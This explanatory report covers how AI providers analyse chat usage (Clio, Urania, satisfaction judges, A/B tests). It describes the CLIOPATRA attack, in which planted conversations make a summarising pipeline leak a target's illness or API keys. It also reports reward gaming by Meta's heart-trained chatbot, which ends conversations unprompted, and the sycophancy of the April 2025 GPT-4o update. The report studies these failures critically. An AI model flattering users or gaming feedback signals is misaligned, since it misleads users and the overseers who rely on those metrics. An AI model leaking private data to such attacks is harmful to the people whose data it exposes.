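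The same fault may have exposed the payment information of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. This included names, email and payment addresses, and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. OpenAI believed that strangers actually saw the data of extremely few people. It fixed the library with help from the library's maintainers and added checks that cached data belongs to the user who requested it.

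On the day of the shutdown, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that users had not been able to see the substance of other users' conversations. After investigating further, OpenAI said that the first message of a new conversation might also have appeared in someone else's history if both users were active around the same time.

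## Studying usage in bulk without reading individual chats

Providers want to know what people use their chatbots for, both to improve them and to notice kinds of misuse that nobody predicted. No team could read the millions of messages that arrive each day, and many users would object if one tried. Several companies therefore have language models read the conversations, and most staff see only descriptions of large groups of conversations.

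Anthropic has published the most detailed account of such a system. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool, which the company uses alongside hierarchical summarisation. Anthropic now calls it Anthropic Insights, but most research on it uses the old name, Clio.

### How Clio groups conversations

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations, often hundreds of thousands. A small language model reads each one and records its "facets", attributes such as the topic or the language. Ordinary software counts simpler things, such as the number of messages. For the tenant's chat, the topic might be "The user wants a letter asking a landlord to return a deposit."

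Another model converts each topic sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that places sentences with similar meanings close together. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into clusters. It chooses a set of centre points, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps. The tenant's chat will probably join others about deposits, even if those users worded their requests differently or wrote in Spanish.

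Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. A larger model reads a sample of topic sentences from each remaining cluster, along with some from other clusters for contrast, and writes a title and a two-sentence description. Another model checks the descriptions for private details. Clio then arranges the clusters, sometimes thousands of them, under broader headings that analysts can browse.

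Tamkin and colleagues applied Clio to a million Claude.ai conversations from October 2024. Web and mobile app development was the largest category, with over 10% of conversations. Smaller clusters covered dream interpretation and games in which Claude played the Dungeon Master. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to discuss elder care. Anthropic also uses Clio to track AI in the economy. In Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), an Anthropic employee described a sample of about a million conversations over seven days, which the company narrowed to those about work.

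Clio can influence training even when the chats aren't used as training data. Anthropic staff quoted by Willison described how the company made Claude less likely to refuse harmless requests. It looked at the topics Clio had found, hired people to write examples on those topics, and generated artificial examples.

### Four layers of privacy

Tamkin and colleagues count as private any information that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees. Clio has four layers of protection:

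1. The model that reads each conversation has instructions to leave private information out of its summary.
2. Clio drops clusters that fall below a minimum number of conversations and accounts.
3. The model that describes each cluster has instructions to leave out private information too.
4. An auditing model rates each description from 1 to 5 for privacy, and Clio removes those that score too low.

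Suppose the tenant's letter includes the landlord's name and address. The first model should reduce this to "a landlord". Even if it fails, the name will appear in the final results only if a description covering dozens or hundreds of disputes includes it and the auditor misses it.

The layers are not fully independent, because three of the four rely on a language model to recognise private information. If one model classifies a private detail as harmless, the others may do the same, a risk that Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. The fourth layer, the minimum cluster size, does not depend on a model's judgment, but it does rely on the conversations in a cluster coming from unconnected people.

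The raw conversations stay in a restricted environment that a few authorised staff can access. Clio therefore limits what most employees see, but Anthropic still holds the text.

### The 2024 tests

To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known subjects in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right subject, while random guessing would get 5% right. On a second set about harmful subjects, such as drug manufacturing, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which also made the test conversations worse.

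Real conversations are probably messier than artificial ones, so a smaller test on real data is useful. Staff compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long chats on several topics, where the summary left some topics out. In another check, about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster did not clearly belong there.

To test privacy, the researchers followed 5,000 real conversations through the system. About 10% of the originals contained private information, as did 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. A prompted model made these judgments, using the same five-point scale as Clio's fourth layer. It had been 98% accurate on 1,237 test examples that Anthropic prepared. But if the model does not recognise a certain kind of leak, both the safeguard and this test will miss it.

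Tamkin and colleagues estimate that analysing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Of this, $45 is for the small model that reads the conversations. A large provider can therefore afford to analyse most of its chats.

### Safety investigations

Clio has fewer protections when Anthropic uses it to look for misuse. The company turns off the minimum cluster size and the final audit, and authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, Anthropic tells users that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations and never analyses a specific person's behaviour, but this can only be true when the company uses Clio for general research.

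In one case, Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff looked into the accounts, concluded that they were part of a coordinated spam operation, and removed them. Clio also found accounts that used the same complex prompt for sexual roleplay, and others that resold access to Claude.

Because Clio groups text by meaning, it can connect requests that a keyword search would miss. But it relies on patterns across conversations, and a single conversation about a planned attack would probably go unnoticed in a larger cluster, so Clio cannot replace the classifiers that score each chat. Anthropic says it does not ban accounts based on a cluster alone.

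Clio can also help find mistakes those classifiers make. Anthropic had Claude rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, and looked for clusters where the ratings and the classifiers' flags disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, possibly because CVs are full of personal details. They had also wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, but often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

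### Opening the tool to outside researchers

In 2026, Anthropic let outsiders design studies of its users' conversations for the first time. Its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with a lab at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each group wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers received cluster descriptions and totals but did not see any of the conversations.

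The conversations came from personal accounts. For METR's study of Claude Code, Anthropic used only conversations from people who had allowed it to train on their data. Anthropic mentions no such condition for the two studies of Claude.ai, so opting out of training may not keep a chat out of this kind of research.

Anthropic's staff reviewed every cluster before sharing the results, and changed or removed less than 5% of the clusters in each study. They withheld descriptions of how users had got around Claude's safeguards, but shared most other evidence of misuse. The company also passes aggregated findings about misuse to its Safeguards team.

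The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Such percentages depend on how Claude interprets the question. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude will find something wrong in every conversation if researchers ask it what went wrong. For example, Claude may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic removed one set of answers from Oxford's results because it suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading clusters.

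Researchers would normally catch such errors by reading some of the conversations, which Clio's privacy rules prevent. The three groups instead tested their questions on public conversations from WildChat. But WildChat contains more casual and creative chats than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked on WildChat failed on Claude's traffic.

Cluster sizes are also imprecise. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and Clio places each conversation in only one cluster, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. The 2024 accuracy figures apply to topics, and Anthropic did not test how well Clio judges users' emotions or Claude's behaviour. Anthropic also advises against using clusters to measure how often harm occurs.

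### Descriptions that quote their sources

The simplest way for a cluster description to leak private information is to copy it from a chat. Mehta (2026) measured this in *CanaryBench* by planting "canaries", such as invented email addresses and phone numbers, in 3,000 artificial conversations. Software grouped the conversations and described each group by quoting examples from it. Of the 52 groups that contained canaries, 50 had descriptions that revealed at least one.

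Mehta then withheld groups with fewer than 25 conversations and used software to mask text that looked like an email address, phone number or other identifier. With these changes, no canaries leaked, but the number of published groups fell 41%, from 54 to 32.

This is a strong argument against quoting users, but it has little bearing on Clio, which writes new descriptions. The perfect result is also partly due to the test's design, because the masking software could recognize the format of the canaries. It would have missed "the baker in our village who is suing her landlord", which could identify someone just as well as a phone number.

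### CLIOPATRA

Someone could also deliberately try to make the system leak information about a particular user. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an attacker could make Clio reveal a person's illness. They attacked their own copy of Clio, built from Anthropic's published description. It contained 1,000 real chats from WildChat, plus artificial medical chats as the targets.

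The attacker already knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of 47 diseases to choose from. They knew how the system worked and could read the cluster descriptions. They planted dozens of conversations designed to join the target's cluster and make Clio's models repeat private details.

The researchers ran the copy with four families of language models and attacked 100 target chats with each. In the version of the attack below, the attacker named a disease only when a description appeared to reveal it:

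| Models running the copy of Clio | Targets for whom the attacker named a disease | Share of those answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from Qwen, a family of Chinese models. Anthropic did not write Clio's instructions for Qwen, so the Claude figure is the better guide to Anthropic's own system. When the attacker guessed about every target and used a language model to interpret the descriptions, they were right about 39% of the targets with Claude and 81% with Qwen. Guesses based on age, gender and symptom alone were right 22% of the time.

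The attack succeeded much less often as the number of other chats grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it revealed the disease of 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. In the largest test, the attacker got few answers, but all of them were correct.

When the researchers gave Clio's auditing model 163 cluster descriptions from which they had extracted a disease, it rated none of them unacceptable. It gave more than half of them the best possible score, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and gender are common information.

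This answer is defensible on the auditor's own scale. Thousands of people may share an age, a gender and a disease, so a stranger who reads the description cannot tell whom it concerns. But the attacker already knows that a particular 47-year-old man has trouble breathing, and can learn his disease from the description. Annamalai and colleagues argue that Anthropic's claim to preserve privacy should cover this case too.

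They also tried the attack on API keys, which are passwords for software and so clearly secret. It recovered the keys from 56 of 100 artificial requests to build an app. The requests included an instruction to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made the key more likely to appear in Clio's first summary. In the other 44 cases, the summary had left the key out and the attack failed.

### Anthropic's audit and the researchers' answer

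When Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but questioned whether anyone could carry out the attack in practice. It said it was exploring better filters and tighter limits on access to Clio.

For the August 2026 pilot, Anthropic asked a security and privacy lab at Imperial College London to examine the clusters it was about to publish. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits. Its researchers could not identify any users, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy violation, but plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

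Anthropic separately considered whether an attacker could plant conversations in a study, and judged this "possible, but so difficult that it is far out of proportion to the ...". The attacker would not know when a study was taking place or what it was about, because Anthropic publishes these details afterwards. The planted chats would also have to enter a random sample, form a large enough cluster, and get past automated and human review.

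Random sampling makes it much harder to attack a study by planting chats in it. If Anthropic sampled one conversation in 100, an attacker who needed 50 planted chats in the study would have to send about 5,000, and the study would still have only a 1% chance of including the target's conversation. In the *CLIOPATRA* tests, the target's chat was always in the dataset.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit does not rule out their attack. They argue that outside access creates a new kind of attacker, a researcher on the project or an acquaintance of one, who knows what the study will ask. Clio's privacy would then depend mainly on how hard it is to send Claude large numbers of conversations, which people who misuse AI services reportedly do routinely. Annamalai's team also showed that planted chats could produce descriptions that looked innocent to a human reviewer.

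The two sides largely address different questions. Imperial's audit is good evidence that a reader of the published clusters could not identify anyone. But the auditors received existing clusters, so they could not test the effect of planted chats. Anthropic considers malicious researchers mainly as people who might slip something into a study's questions, which its staff review. It does not discuss a researcher who also plants conversations. The danger to an ordinary user still seems small, because an attacker would have to single them out, know a good deal about them and be lucky with the sample.

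### Differential privacy

Clio's protections have no mathematical guarantee, so measuring how well they work requires attacking them. Differential privacy provides such a guarantee by limiting in advance how much any one conversation can affect what a company publishes.

Imagine that a provider runs the same study twice, once with the tenant's conversation and once without it. If both runs are almost equally likely to produce any given result, then a reader of the result can learn very little about that conversation. To achieve this, software adds random noise to the figures. In the notation of Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, an analysis M is differentially private if

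Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here x and x′ are two sets of conversations that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation, and E is any set of possible results. ε (epsilon), often called the privacy budget, controls how far the two probabilities can differ, so a smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, which can be zero, and e is about 2.718.

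Suppose 400 conversations in a study concern rental deposits. With ε = 1 and a standard type of noise, the published count would be within two of the true figure about 93% of the time. Someone who knew about the other 399 conversations and saw a published count of 400 could not be sure whether the tenant's conversation was included. With ε = 0.04, the count would typically be off by about 25, which hardly matters for a group of 400 but is more than twice the size of a group of ten.

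The guarantee holds whatever the other conversations contain, so an attacker cannot weaken it by planting chats. It also does not depend on a language model detecting names. However, it offers little protection if the company chooses a very large ε. The probability of a result can differ by a factor of up to 2.7 at ε = 1, and up to about 72 billion at ε = 25.

### What Urania keeps and loses

Liu and colleagues at Google built Urania to produce descriptions like Clio's with this guarantee. Like Clio, it summarises conversations and groups them by meaning, but it adds noise when it chooses the centres of the groups and when it counts the conversations in each. It skips groups whose noisy count is too small.

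Urania differs most in how it writes descriptions. For each sampled conversation, a model selects up to five keywords from a list of about 200. Software counts the keywords in each group, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common keywords. The model that writes the description receives only these keywords. If the tenant's chat includes the landlord's name, the name can't reach the description, even if the first model fails to remove it.

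The method loses a lot of detail. Liu and colleagues compared its results on a public set of chats with those of a simplified, non-private version of Clio:

| | Loosest privacy setting | Strictest privacy setting |
|---|---|---|
| Total ε, adding up the steps | 17 | 5 |
| Groups in the results | About 3,700 | About 300 |
| Share of the non-private version's topics that Urania also found | 72.3% | 7.8% |

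In one conversation, a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. The non-private system placed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania placed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A model used as a judge still chose Urania's descriptions in 62–70% of comparisons. Liu and colleagues suspect that people would be more likely than the model to notice what those descriptions leave out.

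Google has since used more data to achieve much stronger privacy than in these results, where even the strictest setting lost most topics and still allowed probabilities to differ by a factor of 148. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. It reports results on roughly 800 clusters with a total ε of at most 0.04, which limits the difference in probability to about 4%. Random sampling strengthens the guarantee, because any particular conversation was probably not in the study.

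The clusters in that study are quite specific. One is about making people in photos look bald, and another about visualising organic chemistry reactions. Tucker-Ray and colleagues did not measure how many topics the system missed, and the noise prevented them from precisely comparing the language people used.

Google's guarantee also covers each conversation separately, not all of a person's conversations together. For someone with 50 conversations in the study, the effective ε could be as high as 2, which raises the allowed difference from 4% to a factor of about 7.4. Liu and colleagues list user-level protection as an unsolved problem.

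Annamalai and colleagues also tested their attack on Urania. With ε = 25, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's confident answers were right, depending on the models, compared with 100% for Clio. With ε = 50, the attack was fully reliable against one of the four model families. The researchers note that both settings are weaker than a real system should use. The tests support the theory, though one of the researchers, Kairouz, works at Google and helped develop Urania, so he has an interest in the comparison.

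Differential privacy protects people from readers of the results, but it does not stop the company from looking at the original conversations. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that adds confidential computing to address this. A phone encrypts the data before sending it, and only approved programs can obtain the key. A language model running on protected hardware sorts each item into a category, and Google's analysts receive only totals with random noise added. Outsiders can check which programs are approved.

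Google has used this system to study the topics of transcripts in its Recorder app. The system does not yet protect against side channels, such as clues from how long a program takes to run. Clio has no comparable barrier between Anthropic and the text.

### Similar systems at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google

Much less is public about how other companies' systems resist attack. Annamalai and colleagues compare three of them, based on the companies' descriptions.

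For its study of how people use ChatGPT, OpenAI first removed personal details from the chats with an internal tool called Privacy Filter. Five classifiers then labeled the chats from fixed lists, the longest of which had 333 entries. OpenAI published only results that combined at least 100 users. A fixed label cannot contain a sentence from a chat, so this design is less likely to leak private information than Clio's written descriptions. The 100-user minimum does not fully protect individuals, though, because someone who controlled 99 of the 100 accounts in a result and knew their labels could work out the last label from the total.

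Microsoft's system for studying health conversations in Copilot, its chatbot, is closer to Clio. Software removes personal details, and language models summarise the conversations, group them and name the groups. Microsoft says the summaries do not reproduce users' words, but does not explain how it enforces this. If Microsoft relies on an instruction to the model, someone might be able to override that instruction with a chat written for that purpose.

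Google also does some of its research without differential privacy. Its ATLAS project, which covered 15 million conversations, relied on removing personal details and summarising what was left.

Annamalai and colleagues believe that all three systems are vulnerable to some form of their attack, because none of the companies' privacy analyses mentions planted conversations, but they have not tried the attack on any of the three. Clio has attracted the most criticism, partly because Anthropic published its instructions to the models, so outsiders could build and test a copy.

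## Quality scores and A/B tests

A provider can learn from cluster descriptions what people ask a chatbot to do, but not whether the answers helped. Providers estimate that by collecting users' reactions, using software to score the quality of conversations, and running A/B tests.

### What providers measure

Users can rate an answer with a thumbs up or down, but few do. In Meta's chatbot they can also press on an answer and add a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

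Behaviour provides far more data. Han and colleagues list signs a provider can count, including whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of their next message, and whether they come back the next day. An app can also record when somebody copies an answer. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says its A/B tests compare thumbs ratings, users' choices between two answers shown side by side, and "usage patterns", which it does not specify.

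All these signals are ambiguous:

| Signal | Usual interpretation | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | The answer was good | The answer agreed with the user's mistaken belief |
| Thumbs down | The answer was wrong or unhelpful | The chatbot rightly refused a request |
| Repeated or rephrased question | The chatbot misunderstood | The user changed their mind about what they wanted |
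| Copied answer | The user found it useful | The user wanted to show a friend a mistake |
| No further message | The user had what they needed | The user gave up |
| Return the next day | The chatbot is useful | Yesterday's answer didn't work |

Software can give clearer signals more weight. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for finding faults in AI agents, gives explicit signals such as a thumbs down a weight of 1.0. Signals that the software infers from the text, such as a rephrased question or an abrupt change of subject, get 0.8 or 0.5. The software multiplies each weight by its confidence that the signal is present, and the conversation goes on to further analysis if the highest result reaches 0.7. For example, if corrections have a weight of 0.8 and the software's confidence that a tenant has corrected the chatbot is 90%, the result is 0.72, which passes. A signal with a weight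 of 0.5 can never reach the threshold, however often it occurs, because the software does not add the results together.

### How a model judge scores a conversation

A model that judges whether users are satisfied needs a definition of satisfaction. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) gives its judge only a few lines of instructions. They define satisfied users as those whose needs the chatbot has met, and tell the model to answer "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "neutral".

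In 2024, Microsoft researchers published SPUR, a method for deriving more detailed criteria from users' own ratings (Lin, Neville and colleagues, *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*). GPT-4 reads conversations that users have rated thumbs up or thumbs down and lists up to three ways the user expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction in each. It then condenses these, one batch at a time, into two rubrics (lists of scoring criteria), one for satisfaction and one for dissatisfaction, and applies both to unrated conversations. The researchers also trained a cheaper model to apply the criteria to large numbers of conversations, and they mention A/B tests as one use for satisfaction estimates.

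The criteria for user satisfaction in *WildFeedback* (2024) include thanking the chatbot, learning something new, following its suggestions, joking with it and sharing more personal details. Sharing personal details is a questionable sign of quality, since a lonely or distressed person may also share more.

In an invented example, a tenant asks for a short letter demanding the return of a £1,200 deposit. The chatbot writes a full page and gives the amount as £1,000. The tenant replies, "It was £1,200, and I asked for something short." The chatbot corrects both mistakes, and the tenant writes, "Perfect, thanks. I'll send it tonight." A model judge starts at 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 and applies this rubric:

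| Criterion | Points | Evidence in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The user corrects a factual error | −1 | "It was £1,200" |
| The user repeats an instruction | −1 | "I asked for something short" |
| The user thanks or praises the chatbot | +1 | "Perfect, thanks" |
| The user plans to use the answer | +1 | "I'll send it tonight" |

The final score is 3, the same as for a conversation in which the user showed no reaction. If the rubric gave two points for using the answer, the score would be 4. Each company chooses its own weights, so a 4 from one company is not comparable with a 4 from another.

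A judge model can return its reasons as well as a score. For one of its tests, *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) has the model list the matching criteria, then give a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a one-sentence explanation. An engineer can check the listed criteria against the conversation. The confidence is harder to interpret because the model generates it as text. Engineers would have to test whether verdicts with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

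Judges can also use behaviour outside the conversation. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) studies AI overviews, the generated answers that search engines show with their results. A model labels each user action as a sign of satisfaction, a sign of dissatisfaction or neutral, then rates the user's overall satisfaction from 1 to 5. Its instructions forbid adding up the labels, so it has to consider the signs together.

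None of these judges could assess the letter's quality from the tenant's last message. If the letter cites the wrong law, the tenant will find out weeks later and may never tell the chatbot.

### Interaction quality in ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from personal accounts and picked one message from each. The study sorted messages into fixed categories and also used GPT-5 to judge the quality of each interaction. GPT-5 read the chosen message along with up to ten earlier messages and the next two. It looked for satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's next message and labelled the interaction Good, Bad or Unknown.

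Excluding Unknown cases, the share of Good interactions rose from about 75% in late 2024 to over 80% by July 2025.

The ratio of Good to Bad interactions varied widely by subject. It was more than 7 for self-expression (including chitchat, relationships and role play), 2.7 for technical help, and 1.7 for multimedia (including making images). These ratios don't show that ChatGPT gives better relationship advice than programming help, because someone whose program crashes knows at once that the answer was wrong and has a reason to write back, while someone who gets bad advice about a partner may not realize it for months.

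The improvement over time is also hard to interpret. ChatGPT may have become more useful or merely more agreeable, and people's uses for it changed. The sample left out minors, users who had opted out of training, and deleted conversations, and satisfaction may have been lower in any of these groups.

The label can also depend on which message the researchers pick. In the invented conversation, the tenant's first request would probably get a Bad label because the next message is a complaint. The complaint would get a Good label because the next message is "Perfect, thanks."

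OpenAI published the instructions for the study's other classifiers but not for this one. A commentary with the same title as the study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, points out that the people who labelled 149 public conversations for the validation hardly agreed with one another on interaction quality. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.13. Without reliable human labels to compare with, nobody can say how accurate GPT-5's labels are. Chatterji and colleagues also compared the labels with users' thumbs ratings, which are better evidence of what users felt but exist only for answers that somebody chose to rate.

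### How much dissatisfaction shows in the text

The user's next message can greatly help a classifier detect whether the user is satisfied with a chatbot's answer, if the user complains in it. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022), a classifier given only the conversation up to the chatbot's answer had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on satisfied and dissatisfied users) of about 75%. Adding the user's next message raised this to about 95%. But the users in that dataset had to write feedback when they saw a bad answer. On conversations without this requirement, a related measure rose only from 65% to 71%, partly because the researchers had not trained the classifier on such conversations.

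In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could identify user messages that followed an unsatisfactory answer. They used a dataset in which ChatGPT users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them, and 17.8% of the 824 user messages followed such an answer. Their measure roughly averages the share of flags that are correct over all possible thresholds, so random guessing would score 17.8%. GPT-5.1 scored about 26% when it read only the user's message, and a small model trained on the data scored about 33%. When GPT-5.1 also read the chatbot's previous answer, its score fell to about 20%, possibly because it mistook ordinary changes of subject for frustration.

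The dataset contains only 107 conversations, so the exact scores are uncertain. But they suggest that people often dislike an answer without showing it in their next message, and a better model can't detect a reaction that the user never expressed.

Even when users give feedback, software may miss it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found feedback in more than half of the later messages in long conversations. Most of it was negative, such as a correction or a rephrased request. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, found only 36% of the feedback in fully labelled conversations, and 39% of the messages it identified as feedback were not feedback. Praise could also be misleading. In a public collection of conversations from people trying out different chatbots, some users praised a model to encourage it to carry out harmful requests.

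High accuracy can hide frequent errors when the thing being detected is uncommon. *WildFeedback* reports that GPT-4 detected signs of satisfaction with 91.7% accuracy, but its precision and recall were both only about 73%. These figures are consistent with about 15% of the examples containing such a sign, in which case a classifier that never detected one would have been right about 85% of the time.

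*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that user feedback is more useful than earlier research suggested, and attributes the underestimate partly to model judges. The researchers had a model plant errors in good answers. In one example, it removed the word "inactive" and its condition from a database command meant to delete inactive users, so the command would delete every user. The same model and a smaller one then revised the answers, with and without simulated user feedback. The larger model fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it.

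The researchers then gave a judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, pairs of revisions in which only the one made with feedback had fixed the error. The judge was given the original question but not the feedback. It chose the corrected answer in 81% of the smaller model's pairs but only 55% of the larger model's. On real conversations, the figures were 54% and 34%. The figures for real conversations are less reliable because a model also labeled which revisions had solved the user's problem, and its labels there agreed only weakly with a human annotator's. The judge could also declare a tie, so it did not necessarily choose the worse answer in the remaining cases. Still, a judge given only questions and answers can miss mistakes that a user would point out.

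### The arithmetic of an A/B test

A noisy score can still be useful in an A/B test, because the provider compares averages over many conversations. Suppose 80% of conversations leave the user satisfied, and a provider wants to know whether a new version raises this to 80.5%. The number of conversations it needs in each group is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

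Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of satisfied users in the two groups. For a 5% significance level, z₁ is 1.96, and the test will wrongly show a difference between equally good versions 5% of the time. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84, and the test will detect a real half-point change 80% of the time.

The first term is about 7.85. The term in square brackets is 0.16 + 0.157 = 0.317, and the difference squared is 0.005² = 0.000025. The provider therefore needs about 100,000 conversations per group.

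This assumes that the provider knows who was satisfied. Suppose instead that a model judge is right 80% of the time, for satisfied and unsatisfied users alike. With the old version, the judge gives a good score to 80% of the satisfied users and, wrongly, to 20% of the unsatisfied ones:

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%

With the new version, the figure is

0.8 × 80.5% + 0.2 × 19.5% = 68.3%

The half-point improvement appears as only 0.3 points in the scores, or 60% of its actual size, because the chance of a good score rises from 20% to 80% when an unsatisfied user becomes satisfied. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so the provider needs 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many conversations. The scores also vary more, because 68% is closer to an even split than 80% is, which raises the requirement by another 37%. In total, the provider needs about 379,000 conversations per group.

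An 80% success rate may be optimistic. In *Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction* (2024), a model matched human labels for users' follow-up questions 71–74% of the time, though it had to choose among more than two categories. If a judge were right 60% of the time, the provider would need about 3.9 million conversations per group.

Two more problems increase the number of conversations the provider needs. If the judge can score only a third of conversations, because the others end without a clear reaction, the provider needs three times as many. The formula also treats conversations as independent, but ten conversations with one cheerful user provide less information than ten with different people.

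ChatGPT has enough traffic for a test with 379,000 conversations in each group, but a small company might never collect that many. Personal ChatGPT accounts sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues. Even at ten messages per conversation, the test would involve only about 0.3% of one day's messages.

If the judge makes different mistakes in the two groups, more data only makes the provider more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose a friendlier version satisfies as many people as the old one, but its unsatisfied users complain more politely, so the judge gives 25% of them a good score instead of 20%. Measured satisfaction then rises from 68% to 69%, more than three times the effect of the real improvement above.

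### Meta's test of heart reactions

Meta has published the results of a live test with this kind of problem. Han and colleagues trained two versions of its chatbot to earn more hearts, one with a moderate incentive and one with a strong incentive, and compared them with a baseline. They randomly assigned users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each:

| Version | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
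|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | None | 0.72% |
| Moderate incentive | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Strong incentive | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the strongly trained chatbot started ending conversations unprompted. When one user typed gibberish several times, the chatbot said goodbye each time. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

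The version of the chatbot that raised hearts by 28% lost 16% of its helpfulness score, which came from a model trained on expert ratings. The paper's introduction, however, says that hearts rose by up to 28% while the chatbot remained helpful and safe. The moderate version is better evidence that increasing hearts is compatible with staying helpful and safe.

Hearts are so rare that a million prompts produced only about 1,000 in the baseline group and 1,097 in the moderate group. The researchers calculated a 3.4% chance of a difference at least this large if the versions were really the same. They treated every prompt as independent, although they had assigned users, not individual prompts, to each version. If each user sent five prompts and their reactions were slightly correlated (a correlation of 0.05), the chance would rise to about 5.3%, just above the usual 5% threshold. The 28% increase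 would still be clearly statistically significant after this correction.

Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with return visits. Among new users, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of answers given a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of using the chatbot in their second week. This does not show that better answers caused more hearts or more return visits, since people who already like chatbots may give more hearts and come back more often.

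### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more serious failure when it updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes, one of which added thumbs ratings as a training signal. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

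Before launch, the update went through OpenAI's usual checks:

| Check | Result | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests of abilities such as maths, coding and chat | Generally good | No launch test tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | The measurements did not show sycophancy in enough detail |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the model "felt" slightly off | Nobody explicitly named sycophancy as the problem |

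OpenAI released an update that had good test results even though a few testers were uneasy about it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and other signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first public explanation, in which it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

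In its longer account on 2 May, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing, release some updates first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase, and announce even subtle changes, with their known limitations.

OpenAI did not publish the A/B results, so outsiders cannot tell how much users preferred the new version or how long the test lasted. But the company had no obvious reason to invent a story in which its own tests gave misleading results, and the sequence of events is credible.

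### Does a satisfied user benefit?

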